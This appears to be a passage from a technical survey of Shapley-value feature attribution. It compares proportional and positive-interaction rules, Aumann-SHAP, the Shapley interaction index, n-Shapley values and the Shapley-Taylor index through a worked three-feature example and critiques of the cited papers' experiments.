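They consider the third step less important than the second, but give an example in which it matters. The model is X_1 + X_2, where the two inputs are independent standard normal variables. A third feature, X_3, has correlation ρ with X_1 but is not used in the model. When ρ = 0.8, the Shapley values assign 34% of the output's variance to X_1, 50% to X_2 and 16% to X_3. The proportional marginal effects rule assigns 50%, 50% and 0%. It applies a proportional rule to the dual game, in which a set's worth is the drop in the total when its features are removed. X_3 alone is worth nothing in that game because X_1 and X_2 determine the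 output.

Zero is the right answer for X_3 if someone wants to know which features the model uses, but not if they want to know which measurements carry information about its output.

The dual game also shows how much a proportional rule depends on the source of its weights. In the three-feature example, each feature is worth 8 in the dual game, because removing any one of them lowers the value from 12 to 4. The weights are therefore equal, and the proportional Shapley value of the dual game is the ordinary Shapley value, 5, 4 and 3. Efficiency allows either choice of weights, but feature 3 gets 0 if the weights measure what a feature adds when it comes first, and 3 if they measure what it adds when it comes last.

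### Dropping negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, object to efficiency itself. They start from another formula for the Shapley value, which for v(∅) = 0 is

φ_i = v(i) + Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × Δ_ij v(T),

where the sum runs over all other features j and all contexts T that contain neither i nor j. The Shapley value is thus the feature's value alone plus a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives with other features. When two features do the same job, these derivatives are negative and lower both values. The proposed rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), replaces every negative derivative with zero.

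The example has one negative derivative, the −2 for features 1 and 2 in the empty context. Its weight is 1/3, so dropping it raises the values of both features by 0.67. Feature 3's value stays at 3 because all derivatives that involve it are non-negative.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (Shapley) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Shares proportional to v(i) | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0 | 12 |
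| Only orderings that start with feature 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| API | 5.67 | 4.67 | 3 | 13.33 |

The API total can exceed v(N), so API does not redivide the dividends. It equals the Shapley value in convex games, meaning games where no pair has a negative derivative in any context.

Chang and colleagues motivate the rule with the function max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8), where each x_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise. Feature 8 alone adds 7 to the total and feature 4 alone adds only 4, yet feature 8 has the lower Shapley value, 2.5 compared with 3.25. API assigns 7 to feature 8 and 4 to feature 4.

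The Shapley ranking is easier to defend than the paper suggests. Removing feature 4 lowers the output by 3, while removing feature 8 lowers it by only 1, because three other features can supply 6 points. API gives each feature in this game the value it has alone, and the eight attributions add up to 32, although the output is only 11. It is reasonable to report what each feature could do, but these attributions don't divide the prediction among the features.

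In their main numerical test, Chang and colleagues divided images into 400 patches and restored the patches in order of attribution until an image classifier's output was almost the same as for the full image. API needed 203 patches on average. A Shapley estimate from the same algorithm, without the step that drops negative derivatives, needed 282. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values, needed 272, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients between a baseline and the input, needed 343. The comparison of 203 with 282 is the most informative, because only the treatment of negative derivatives differs. It supports using API to rank patches, particularly when the aim is to find a small set sufficient for the prediction. It cannot justify the sizes of the attributions, because the test uses only their order. In a separate comparison on individual images, KernelSHAP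 sometimes scored better.

### Shares that depend on the path

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) keeps efficiency and derives the shares from the model. It explains counterfactual changes, such as the difference between a rejected loan application and a modified version that the model would accept. The value v(S) is the change in output when only the features in S move to their new values. To divide a dividend, the method splits each feature's move into m steps and treats each step as a player. The value of a set of steps is the amount of interaction at the point those steps reach. Each feature gets the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With m = 1, the shares are equal. As m grows, they approach the contributions that accumulate when all the features move together in a straight line from the old input to the new one.

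In the model x_1·x_2² + x_3, the pair {1,2} has a dividend of 1 for a move from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). When both features have moved a fraction t of the way, the interaction grows at a rate of t² in x_1 and 2t² in x_2. Integrating these rates over the whole path gives x_1 a share of 1/3 and x_2 a share of 2/3. With 50 steps per feature, the method gives 0.333 and 0.667.

Belahcen and Mussard call these shares the ground truth and the equal split a permanent bias. Their claim holds only for a straight path on this scale. If the second feature is recorded as its square, z = x_2², the model computes the same outputs, but the interaction becomes x_1·z and the shares become 1/2 each.

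Belahcen and Mussard compared equal shares with the new rule on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants. Among the 138 low-scoring applicants with a successful counterfactual, the two rules gave different feature rankings for 17 applicants (12.3%). In a separate case study, one applicant's score rose by 0.657. Under equal shares, 0.333 of the increase went to the applicant's checking account and 0.177 to credit history. Under the new rule, the amounts were 0.439 and 0.093.

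The other experiments are weaker evidence. For a pair of heart patients, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading had a joint dividend of 0.0103. Equal division gave each feature about 0.0034, while the new rule gave cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two 0.0069 and 0.0077. Belahcen and Mussard say this corrects a sign error, but no evidence independent of the method shows which sign is right. The result also lies outside the Harsanyi set, because cholesterol gets a negative share of a positive dividend.

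One test changed the pixels of a handwritten 1 into those of a 7, in order of attribution. The classifier's probability for a 7 reached one half after 4 pixels with the new rule's unequal shares and after 5 with equal shares, and it reached 0.9 after 6 with either rule. When the pixels were ordered by the size of their change, it took 14 to reach one half. Almost all of the gain over that ordering therefore came from using a game-theoretic attribution rather than from the unequal shares.

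### What unequal shares require

Equal shares follow from symmetry, efficiency and linearity, so a rule that divides interactions differently must use information from outside v or weaken one of these axioms.

Weighted values and unequal ordering probabilities bring in information from outside v, and a known causal order is a good reason to do so. Aumann-SHAP uses the model's outputs between the two endpoints, which v does not contain. It therefore assigns different shares for the models x_1·x_2 and x_1·x_2², although both give the same game for a move from 0 to 1 in both features. The proportional Shapley value uses only v and, as Besner points out, satisfies symmetry, but it is not linear. API satisfies neither linearity nor efficiency. When a user has only v and no reason to rank the features, equal shares are the natural default, but they then reflect a lack of information about the features'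 roles, not evidence that the roles are equal.

Any rule with shares λ_i(S) agrees with the Shapley value for feature i exactly when

Σ m(S) × (λ_i(S) − 1/|S|) = 0,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i. This always holds in an additive game, where there is no interaction to divide, and API agrees with the Shapley value there too. In any other game, some choice of shares departs from the Shapley value, but a particular rule may still match it. The proportional value does so whenever all features have the same nonzero value alone.

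Aumann-SHAP needs the stronger condition that the model itself is additive throughout the region between the two inputs. An interaction can appear partway and vanish by the end, leaving a dividend of zero but nonzero shares. Something close to this happened in the German Credit case study, where the checking account and the applicant's other loans had a joint dividend of about −0.001 but received shares of 0.036 and −0.037.

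## The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values

Like the dividends, the Shapley interaction index gives every set of features a coefficient. It averages over all the contexts in which the set could appear, as the Shapley value does for a single feature, whereas the dividends use only the empty context. The idea comes from multicriteria decision making, the study of choices between options scored on several criteria. According to *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, Murofushi and Soneda proposed an index for pairs of criteria in 1993, and Grabisch extended it to sets of any size. Grabisch and Roubens then derived it from axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999).

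### Joining the queue as a block

The random queue behind the Shapley value needs only one change. The members of S join as a single block, in random order with the other features. The index I(S) is the average discrete derivative of S in the context T, the set of features ahead of the block:

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that share no feature with S. A single feature is a block of one, so I(i) = φ_i.

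In the three-feature example, the block {1,2} is equally likely to arrive before or after feature 3, so I(12) is the average of the derivatives −2 and 4, which is 1. For {1,3} the derivatives 0 and 6 average to 3, and for {2,3} the derivatives 2 and 8 average to 5. The triple's only context is the empty set, so its index equals its dividend, 6.

The index also has a simple form in dividends. The dividend of a larger set T that contains S counts only if all the other members of T are ahead of the block. The block is the last of these |T| − |S| + 1 arrivals with probability 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), so

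I(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain S, including S itself.

| S | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend m(S) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index I(S) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Each pair's Shapley interaction index is the pair's dividend plus half of the triple's dividend. For features 1 and 2, the dividend is −2 and the index is 1, so the two have opposite signs.

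Grabisch and colleagues give another description, in which every feature outside S is present with probability p, independently of the others. The expected derivative of {1,2} is then −2 + 6p. The dividend is its value at p = 0, and the Shapley interaction index is its average as p goes from 0 to 1. On average, features 1 and 2 therefore overlap when feature 3 is present less than a third of the time and reinforce each other when it is present more often. The index can also be zero when features interact. If the triple's dividend were 4, the derivatives of {1,2} would be −2 without feature 3 and 2 with it, which average to zero.

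Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, give a rough way to interpret the index's sign for one common family of decision models. If the index is positive, the model behaves like a minimum, where an option must do well on all the criteria, and if it is negative, the model behaves like a maximum, where one good score is enough.

### The axioms for interactions

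The four axioms for single features have natural extensions to sets. Tsai and colleagues state them for a given maximum order, the largest size of set that gets a coefficient:

- Linearity: as for single features, with coefficients in place of values.
- Symmetry: if features i and j contribute the same amount to every set of other features, exchanging one for the other in a set does not change the set's coefficient.
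- Dummy: if a feature contributes nothing to any set, every set that contains it has a coefficient of zero.
- Efficiency: the coefficients of all non-empty sets up to the maximum order add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Grabisch and Roubens use only the first three axioms, with a stronger dummy axiom. If a feature adds the same amount to every set, its coefficient is that amount, and every larger set that contains the feature gets zero. All interactions are therefore zero in an additive game.

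These three axioms already require the coefficient of a set to be a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives. Linearity makes the coefficient of {1,2} a weighted sum of the values v(T). Feature 1 is a dummy in the unanimity game of any set without it, so the coefficient of {1,2} must be zero in these games. The weights on v(T) and v(T ∪ {1}) must therefore be negatives of each other for every T without feature 1. The same holds for feature 2, which produces the plus and minus signs of the discrete derivative. Symmetry then makes the weight of a context depend only on the number of features in it and in the set. The axioms don't determine how much weight contexts of each size get.

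Grabisch and Roubens settle this with a recursive axiom. For any feature j in S, the interaction of S must equal the interaction of the rest of S when j is always present, minus the same interaction when j is absent. For a pair, this is a difference between two Shapley values. With feature 2 always present, feature 1 adds 2 if it arrives before feature 3 and 8 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 5. With feature 2 absent, feature 1 adds 4 either way, so its Shapley value is 4 and the difference is 1, as before.

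An equivalent form of the axiom merges the pair into one feature. The merged feature {1,2} adds 4 when it comes before feature 3 and 12 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 8. Without feature 2, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4, and without feature 1, feature 2 has a Shapley value of 3, so the interaction is 8 − 4 − 3 = 1. Grabisch and Roubens prove that if either form is added to their three axioms, only one index has the Shapley values as its coefficients on single features.

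Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is less natural than the others and serves mainly to make the index unique. This is a fair objection, but the same index also follows from a condition that is easier to defend. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) lists axioms that replace the recursive one with a condition on partnerships, which are sets of features that have no effect unless all their members are present. A partnership behaves like one feature, so its coefficient must equal the Shapley value of a single feature that takes its place. For example, if a model can use a date only when it has the day, month and year, the coefficient of those three columns together must equal the Shapley value of a single date column that replaces them.

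### Why the index is not efficient

The single features in the example have coefficients of 5, 4 and 3, which sum to v(N) = 12. The pairs add 9 and the triple adds 6, for a total of 27. Since the Shapley values always sum to v(N) − v(∅), efficiency could hold only if all the other coefficients summed to zero.

The excess comes from counting the same dividends several times. The dividend of a pair counts half in each of its two features and fully in the pair itself, for a total of 2. The dividend of a triple counts one third in each of its three features, half in each of its three pairs and fully in the triple itself, for a total of 3.5. For a set of t features the total is (2^(t+1) − 2)/(t + 1), which is 186 for ten features.

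Some descriptions of the index nevertheless list efficiency among its axioms. Ridaoui and colleagues include it, but their version requires only that the coefficients of single features add up to v(N).

The index is still a sound measure of how strongly features interact on average. But its coefficients do not divide a prediction into parts, so a coefficient of 5 for {2,3} does not mean that this interaction accounts for 5 of the 12 points to be explained.

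### The repair by n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency by correcting the smaller sets each time larger ones get coefficients. Their n-Shapley values, written Φ_n(S) here, have maximum order n. They start from the Shapley values at n = 1 and continue as follows:

- If S has n features, Φ_n(S) = I(S).
- If S has fewer than n features, Φ_n(S) = Φ_(n−1)(S) + B_(n−|S|) × Σ I(T), where the sum runs over all sets T of n features that contain S.

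The numbers B_k are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B_0 = 1, B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6, B_3 = 0, B_4 = −1/30. They appear because the corrections to existing coefficients must cancel what the new sets add to the total. A new pair adds I(ij) and changes the coefficients of its two features by B_1 × I(ij) each, so 1 + 2B_1 = 0. A new triple adds I(ijk) and changes the coefficients of its three pairs by B_1 × I(ijk) each and its three single features by B_2 × I(ijk) each, so 1 + 3B_1 + 3B_2 = 0. Each further order gives one equation with one new unknown, and the Bernoulli numbers solve these equations.

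At order two, each feature's value falls by half the sum of its pair indices. Feature 1 goes from 5 to 5 − (1 + 3)/2 = 3, feature 2 from 4 to 4 − (1 + 5)/2 = 1, and feature 3 from 3 to 3 − (3 + 5)/2 = −1. At order three, each pair's value falls by half of the triple's index, which is 6, and each single feature's value rises by a sixth of it.

| Maximum order | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Total |
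|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | | | | | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The last row consists of the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values always equal the dividends when n is the number of features d, so they range from the Shapley values at n = 1 to the dividends at n = d. Grabisch and colleagues had already used the Bernoulli numbers to recover the dividends from the complete interaction index.

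Between the two ends, the coefficient of a set is its own dividend plus a multiple of every dividend too large to have a coefficient of its own:

Φ_n(S) = m(S) + Σ c(S,T) m(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have more than n features. With r = |T| − |S|, the multiplier is

c(S,T) = Σ (r choose k) × B_k / (r − k + 1), for k from 0 to n − |S|.

For a single feature and the triple at order two, this is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, which gives the coefficients 3, 1 and −1 again. (Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem has n − |S| in place of r in the binomial, which would give feature 1 a coefficient of 4.5 and a total of 16.5 in the example.) If only subsets of at most n features have nonzero dividends, the sum is zero and the n-Shapley values equal the dividends, which is why they can recover the parts of an additive model.

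### SHAP interaction values and computation

The best-known n-Shapley values are older than the name. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which are the case n = 2 in the form of a matrix. Each pair's index appears as two equal halves, one on each side of the diagonal, and the diagonal holds what remains of each feature's Shapley value, its "main effect". In the example:

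| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Feature 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 3 |

Each row adds up to a feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix adds up to 12. Each off-diagonal cell contains only half of an interaction, which is easy to overlook when comparing the matrix with other indices. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) extends the row sums to a dataset by putting each cell's values for all samples into a vector. The vectors in a feature's row then add up to its vector of SHAP values.

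The recursive axiom is useful for computing pair interactions. To get all of feature j's pair interactions, one computes the other features' SHAP values with j present and again with j absent, then takes the differences. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this with a fast SHAP algorithm for decision trees, which greatly reduces the computation needed. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) adapts an exact method for causal models to the interaction index.

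For other models, *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) estimates the index from a sample of subsets. The weight of v(T) in I(S) depends only on the sizes of S, T and their overlap, so each evaluation of the model improves the estimates for all sets. The resulting n-Shapley values still add up to v(N) − v(∅). For a language model that classified a film review as positive or negative, the method found strongly positive coefficients for "is" with "not" and for "not" with "bad".

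Errors in v are a separate problem, and they arise because v is usually an average over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their effect with a checkerboard function, whose only true interaction involves k features. With k = 3, small samples produced spurious coefficients on smaller sets of features, but these vanished as the sample grew. With k = 7, a practical number of samples was enough to detect the interaction reliably but not to measure it precisely.

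They found a similar pattern when they computed coefficients up to order ten for a nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting times with ten features. As the sample grew from 500 to 133,549, one feature's coefficient moved only from 0.113 to 0.117, while one pair's coefficient went from 0.0059 to −0.0025. The signs of small interaction coefficients are therefore unreliable unless the sample is large.

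### Equal shares of any efficient index

Dividing each of the order-two coefficients equally among the features in its subset gives the Shapley values. Feature 1 gets 3 + (1 + 3)/2 = 5, feature 2 gets 1 + (1 + 5)/2 = 4, and feature 3 gets −1 + (3 + 5)/2 = 3. The same is true of the dividends and of every other index that satisfies the four interaction axioms, at any maximum order.

To prove this, let c(S) be the coefficients of such an index and let

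a_i = Σ c(S) / |S|,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain i and have a coefficient. The numbers a_i satisfy Shapley's own axioms:

- Linearity holds because a_i is a fixed weighted sum of coefficients that are themselves linear in the game.
- Dummy holds because every set that contains a dummy feature has a coefficient of zero.
- Symmetry holds because two interchangeable features i and j get equal shares from any set that contains both. Every other set that contains i has a counterpart with j in its place and the same coefficient.
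- Efficiency holds because the |S| shares of c(S) add up to c(S), and all the coefficients together add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Only the Shapley value satisfies these four axioms, so a_i = φ_i.

The shares a_i can equal the Shapley values only if the coefficients are efficient, meaning that they add up to v(N) − v(∅), as the Shapley values do. In the example, dividing the uncorrected interaction index at maximum order two among the features gives each feature 7, so the total is too high by 9 and all differences between the features are lost.

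Bordt and von Luxburg draw n-Shapley values as a bar chart by splitting each interaction equally among the features involved. Each feature has one bar, with a segment for its share of the interactions of each order. The segments add up to the feature's Shapley value. The chart shows how much of an attribution comes from interactions, but generally not which features interact.

The result also means that recovering the Shapley values is no evidence that one index describes the interactions better than another. At maximum order two, an index must distribute the triple's dividend over the single features and the pairs. If each single feature gets a fraction a and each pair a fraction b, efficiency requires only that 3a + 3b = 1. The n-Shapley values use a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. The index in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses a = 0 and b = 1/3. Faith-Shap uses the same fractions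 as the n-Shapley values for a triple, but different ones for larger sets. In every case, dividing each pair's coefficient equally between its two features gives the Shapley values 5, 4 and 3.

### Why a feature's coefficient changes with the maximum order

Feature 1 has a coefficient of 5 at maximum order one, 3 at order two and 4 at order three, although v is the same throughout. The difference lies in how much of each dividend the coefficient includes:

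| Maximum order | From m(1) = 4 | From m(12) = −2 | From m(13) = 0 | From m(123) = 6 | Coefficient of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At order one, feature 1's coefficient includes its share of every interaction it takes part in. At order two, the pairs have their own coefficients, so their dividends no longer count toward feature 1's. The triple still has no coefficient, so each of the three pairs receives half of the triple's dividend of 6. The pairs therefore receive 9 in total, and the single features offset the excess of 3 with −1 each. At order three, the triple has its own coefficient and no correction is necessary.

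The coefficient of −1 for feature 3 at order two is entirely such a correction. Adding feature 3 never lowers the value of any set in this game. A negative "main effect" in a SHAP interaction matrix therefore does not by itself show that a feature lowers the output.

The corrections grow with the number of features in the interaction. At order two, a dividend of 1 on a set of t features gives 1/(t − 1) to each pair in the set and 1/t − 1/2 to each single feature. With ten features, the 45 pairs get 5 in total and the ten single features get −4. These totals correctly sum to 1, but both are much larger in magnitude than the effect they describe. This is a serious weakness of low-order n-Shapley values for models with interactions among many features, and the order-two values alone don't show it.

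The order-two coefficient of feature i equals its Shapley value exactly when its pair indices I(ij) sum to zero over all other features j. In the earlier game, where each pair has a dividend of −1 and the triple has a dividend of 3, the single features have dividends of 4, 2 and 0, which are also their Shapley values. Each pair index is −1 + 3/2 = 1/2, so the order-two coefficients are 3.5, 1.5 and −0.5. A feature's coefficient can therefore be the same at orders one and three but different at order two.

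Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, show a change of this kind in a model of Californian house prices. For a property in San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, the Shapley values of latitude and longitude were both positive. At order two, the positive effect of latitude disappeared and the pair had a positive coefficient. Latitude and longitude identify San Francisco only together, and at order one their joint effect has to be divided between the two features. A reader looking only at the single-feature coefficients at order two would conclude that latitude did not raise the predicted price, although the model uses it to locate the property.

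## The Shapley-Taylor index

In the n-Shapley values, an interaction too large to have its own coefficient changes the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside it. This is why feature 3 got −1 at order two. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal proposed an alternative index that assigns such interactions only to the largest sets that have coefficients.

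### Two rules for two sizes of set

For a maximum order k, the index has two rules:

- A set with fewer than k features gets its dividend, m(S).
- A set with exactly k features gets its average discrete derivative over all orderings of the features. In each ordering, the context consists of the features that come before every member of the set.

At k = 1 only the second rule applies, and the index is the Shapley value.

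At order two, the single features in the three-feature example get their dividends, 4, 2 and 0. For the pair {1,2}, feature 3 comes before both members in one third of the orderings. The derivative is 4 in those orderings and −2 in the others, so {1,2} gets (2/3)·(−2) + (1/3)·4 = 0. Similarly, {1,3} gets (2/3)·0 + (1/3)·6 = 2 and {2,3} gets (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·8 = 4.

The Shapley interaction index uses the same derivatives but adds the pair as a block, which puts feature 3 ahead of it half of the time. Here the two members arrive separately, so fewer features come before both of them, and small contexts get more weight. Counting the orderings gives a closed formula for a set S of k features:

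ST_k(S) = (k/d) × Σ Δ_S v(T) / (d − 1 choose |T|),

where the sum runs over all sets T that share no feature with S. In dividends, the formula is

ST_k(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| choose k),

where T now runs over all sets that contain S. The dividend of T enters the derivative of S only if the other members of T all come before S, which means that S consists of the last k members of T to arrive. Each ordering therefore assigns the whole of m(T) to one set of k features. Over all orderings, every subset of T with k members gets an equal share. The triple's dividend of 6, for example, adds 2 to each pair.

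| Maximum order | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | | | | | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Each coefficient changes only once, when the maximum order rises above the size of its set. The coefficient of feature 1 drops from 5 to 4 and stays there, whereas its n-Shapley values were 5, 3 and 4.

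The order-two coefficients of single features differ from the Shapley values, but adding half of each pair's coefficient to each of its two features gives the Shapley values, as it does for any index that satisfies the four interaction axioms. Feature 1 gets 4 + (0 + 2)/2 = 5, feature 2 gets 2 + (0 + 4)/2 = 4, and feature 3 gets 0 + (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If every set with more than k features has a zero dividend, there are no higher-order dividends to share out, so each Shapley-Taylor coefficient is the dividend of its set and equals the corresponding n-Shapley value.

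### The interaction distribution axiom

The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms do not determine how to divide a large interaction among smaller sets. Sundararajan and colleagues settle this with the interaction distribution axiom. It requires that, in any constant multiple of the unanimity game of a set T, every proper subset of T with fewer than k features gets a coefficient of zero.

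To prove that only one index satisfies all five axioms, it is enough to consider the unanimity game of each set T, because linearity extends the result to every other game. The dummy axiom gives zero to any set that contains a feature outside T. Two cases remain:

- If T has fewer than k features, the new axiom gives zero to all of its smaller subsets. Only T itself is left, and by efficiency it gets 1.
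- If T has k or more features, the new axiom gives zero to all of its subsets with fewer than k. The subsets with exactly k features get equal coefficients by symmetry, and these add up to 1 by efficiency, so each is 1/(|T| choose k).

These are the weights in the dividend formula.

### Why "Taylor"

A Taylor series approximates a function at one point from its derivatives at another, and a remainder term accounts for the error if the series stops early. Here the function is the multilinear extension of v, which is the expected value of the game when each feature i is present independently with probability x_i. This extension is the polynomial in dividends with x_i in place of z_i.

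If every feature has the same probability p, the extension of the example is 6p + 6p³, which rises from 0 at p = 0 to 12 at p = 1. At order two, the series around p = 0 stops after the linear term, which contributes 6 at p = 1. This is the sum of the single features' coefficients, 4 + 2 + 0. The remainder, 12 − 6 = 6, is the sum of the pairs' coefficients.

In general, sets with fewer than k features get the terms of the series and sets with k features divide the remainder:

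ST_k(S) = ∫ k(1 − p)^(k−1) × D_S(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1,

where D_S(p) is the expected derivative of S when every other feature is present with probability p. For {1,2} this is the −2 + 6p that the Shapley interaction index averages with equal weight on all p. The Shapley-Taylor index uses the weight 2(1 − p), which falls from 2 to 0 as p rises, and gets 0 instead of 1. At k = 1 the weight is constant, and the formula becomes Owen's result of 1972 that the Shapley value is an integral of the extension's gradient along the diagonal.

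### Comparison with the Shapley interaction index

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley-Taylor index with the Shapley interaction index on two functions. The first is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c·x_1·x_2·x_3, where each x_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. At order two, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair, so the pairs add up to c. The Shapley interaction index gives c/2 to each pair, so the pairs add up to 3c/2. This amplification grows with the size of the interaction.

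The inflated pair indices can also give main effects an apparently wrong sign. Subtracting half of each pair's index from the Shapley values, as SHAP interaction values do, gives each feature a main effect of 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its formula.) This is negative when c > 6, although no feature ever lowers the output.

The second function is a majority vote, which equals 1 when at least half of the features are present. With three features, the derivative of a pair is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. Sundararajan and colleagues consider 0 wrong for a function that consists entirely of interaction. They also object that the Shapley interaction index gives the triple −2, and that its sum over all sets diverges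 with alternating signs as features are added, from −1 for three features to 7 for five and −33 for seven.

The amplification is a defect if the coefficients are supposed to divide a prediction. The majority vote is weaker evidence of a defect. A pair index of 0 is correct because two voters reinforce each other as often as they replace each other. The −2 is the triple's dividend, so the Shapley-Taylor index also gives −2 at order three. With eleven voters, both indices give the full set a coefficient of −252 at order eleven. The Shapley-Taylor results look simpler mainly because they stop at pairs.

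### Applications

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the pairwise index to three models. The first was a convolutional network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. They removed a word by setting its embedding (the vector that represents it) to zero, and reported each interaction as a fraction of the total change in score. In a review containing "won't be disappointed", the negation had an interaction of 0.778. The word "both" strengthened "inspiring" by 0.1. "Crisp" had an interaction of 0.48 with the "A" that opened the review, although "A" had almost no effect of its own. Praise for an actor-director's "terrific" effort had an interaction of −0.545. They attribute this to reviewers usually expressing their own opinions in the first person.

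The second model was a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston from 13 features. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning that their interaction had the opposite sign to their main effects. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that correlated features cause this. Since they replaced missing features with fixed averages, correlation could affect the result only through what the forest had learned.

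The third model, QANet, answers questions about a passage of text. Earlier analyses examined whether such models ignore important words in the question. The pairwise index also identified which words in the passage the model matched with these question words, such as "percent" for "percentage".

These examples show that the coefficients can be informative, but Sundararajan and colleagues chose interesting cases and did not compare the index with another on the same models. For the two text models, they first used integrated gradients to choose a few influential words, because the exact formula needs exponentially many evaluations. This shortcut could miss words that matter only in combination.

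Some later work uses the name Shapley-Taylor for a different index. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, used one such index, for pairs of features, to study language, speech and image models. They remove two features from the complete input, separately and together, and divide the size of the resulting discrete derivative by the size of the original output. This measures the interaction only in the context where all other features are present, and it discards the sign. In the language model BERT, words within an idiom interacted more strongly than average pairs. In a speech model, neighbouring sounds interacted more around consonant-vowel boundaries than around boundaries between two consonants. Both findings fit what linguists would expect, but they don't test the Shapley-Taylor weighting.

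### Lower orders see only the empty context

Tsai and colleagues object that the index favours the top order too much. Below order k, a coefficient depends only on the set's effect when no other feature is present. In the example, feature 3 gets 0 at every maximum order above one, although it adds 8 when the other two features are present. The top-order coefficients then have to include all the larger interactions, and they argue that this makes the coefficients at the top order and below it less faithful to the model.

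The top-order coefficients also give more weight to small contexts. With ten features, a pair's coefficient puts a weight of 1/5 on the empty context and 1/45 on the context of all eight other features. The Shapley interaction index puts 1/9 on each. The difference matters when studying how features behave in the input the model actually received.

Sundararajan and colleagues accept the imbalance because any efficient index with a limited order must assign the larger interactions somewhere. The Shapley value assigns them all to single features. Their axiom keeps larger interactions out of the lower-order coefficients, so each of those coefficients measures only one interaction. A user who wants to separate larger interactions can raise k, but this requires more computation and makes the explanation longer. They acknowledge that other divisions are possible, such as applying the Shapley value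 twice, which spreads the dividend of a set of t features evenly over the t² cells of a feature-by-feature matrix. They knew of no axiom that would single out this division.

The choice is defensible for decomposing the game, since the lower-order coefficients are exact dividends. But it is a poor choice for measuring the importance of single features, because anyone who read only the single-feature coefficients would conclude that feature 3 does nothing, unless they also added its shares of the pairs.

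### Computing and extending the index

Below the top order, the index takes little computation because the dividend of S depends only on the values of the 2^|S| subsets of S. The top-order coefficients require all 2^d values, so Sundararajan and colleagues suggest averaging over a sample of orderings instead. According to *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026), newer estimators such as SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ use sampled subsets, and the software library shapiq collects these estimators.

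The index can also be computed from dividends, and one set of dividends is enough to compute many indices. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) expresses the Shapley-Taylor index, among others, in terms of dividends. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, fit decision trees to a sample of values v(T) and then compute the trees' coefficients exactly. A subset reaches a leaf of a tree if it contains certain features and lacks certain others, so the dividends of each leaf have a simple formula. Computing each coefficient as a weighted sum of these dividends over the leaves takes time proportional to the size of the trees.

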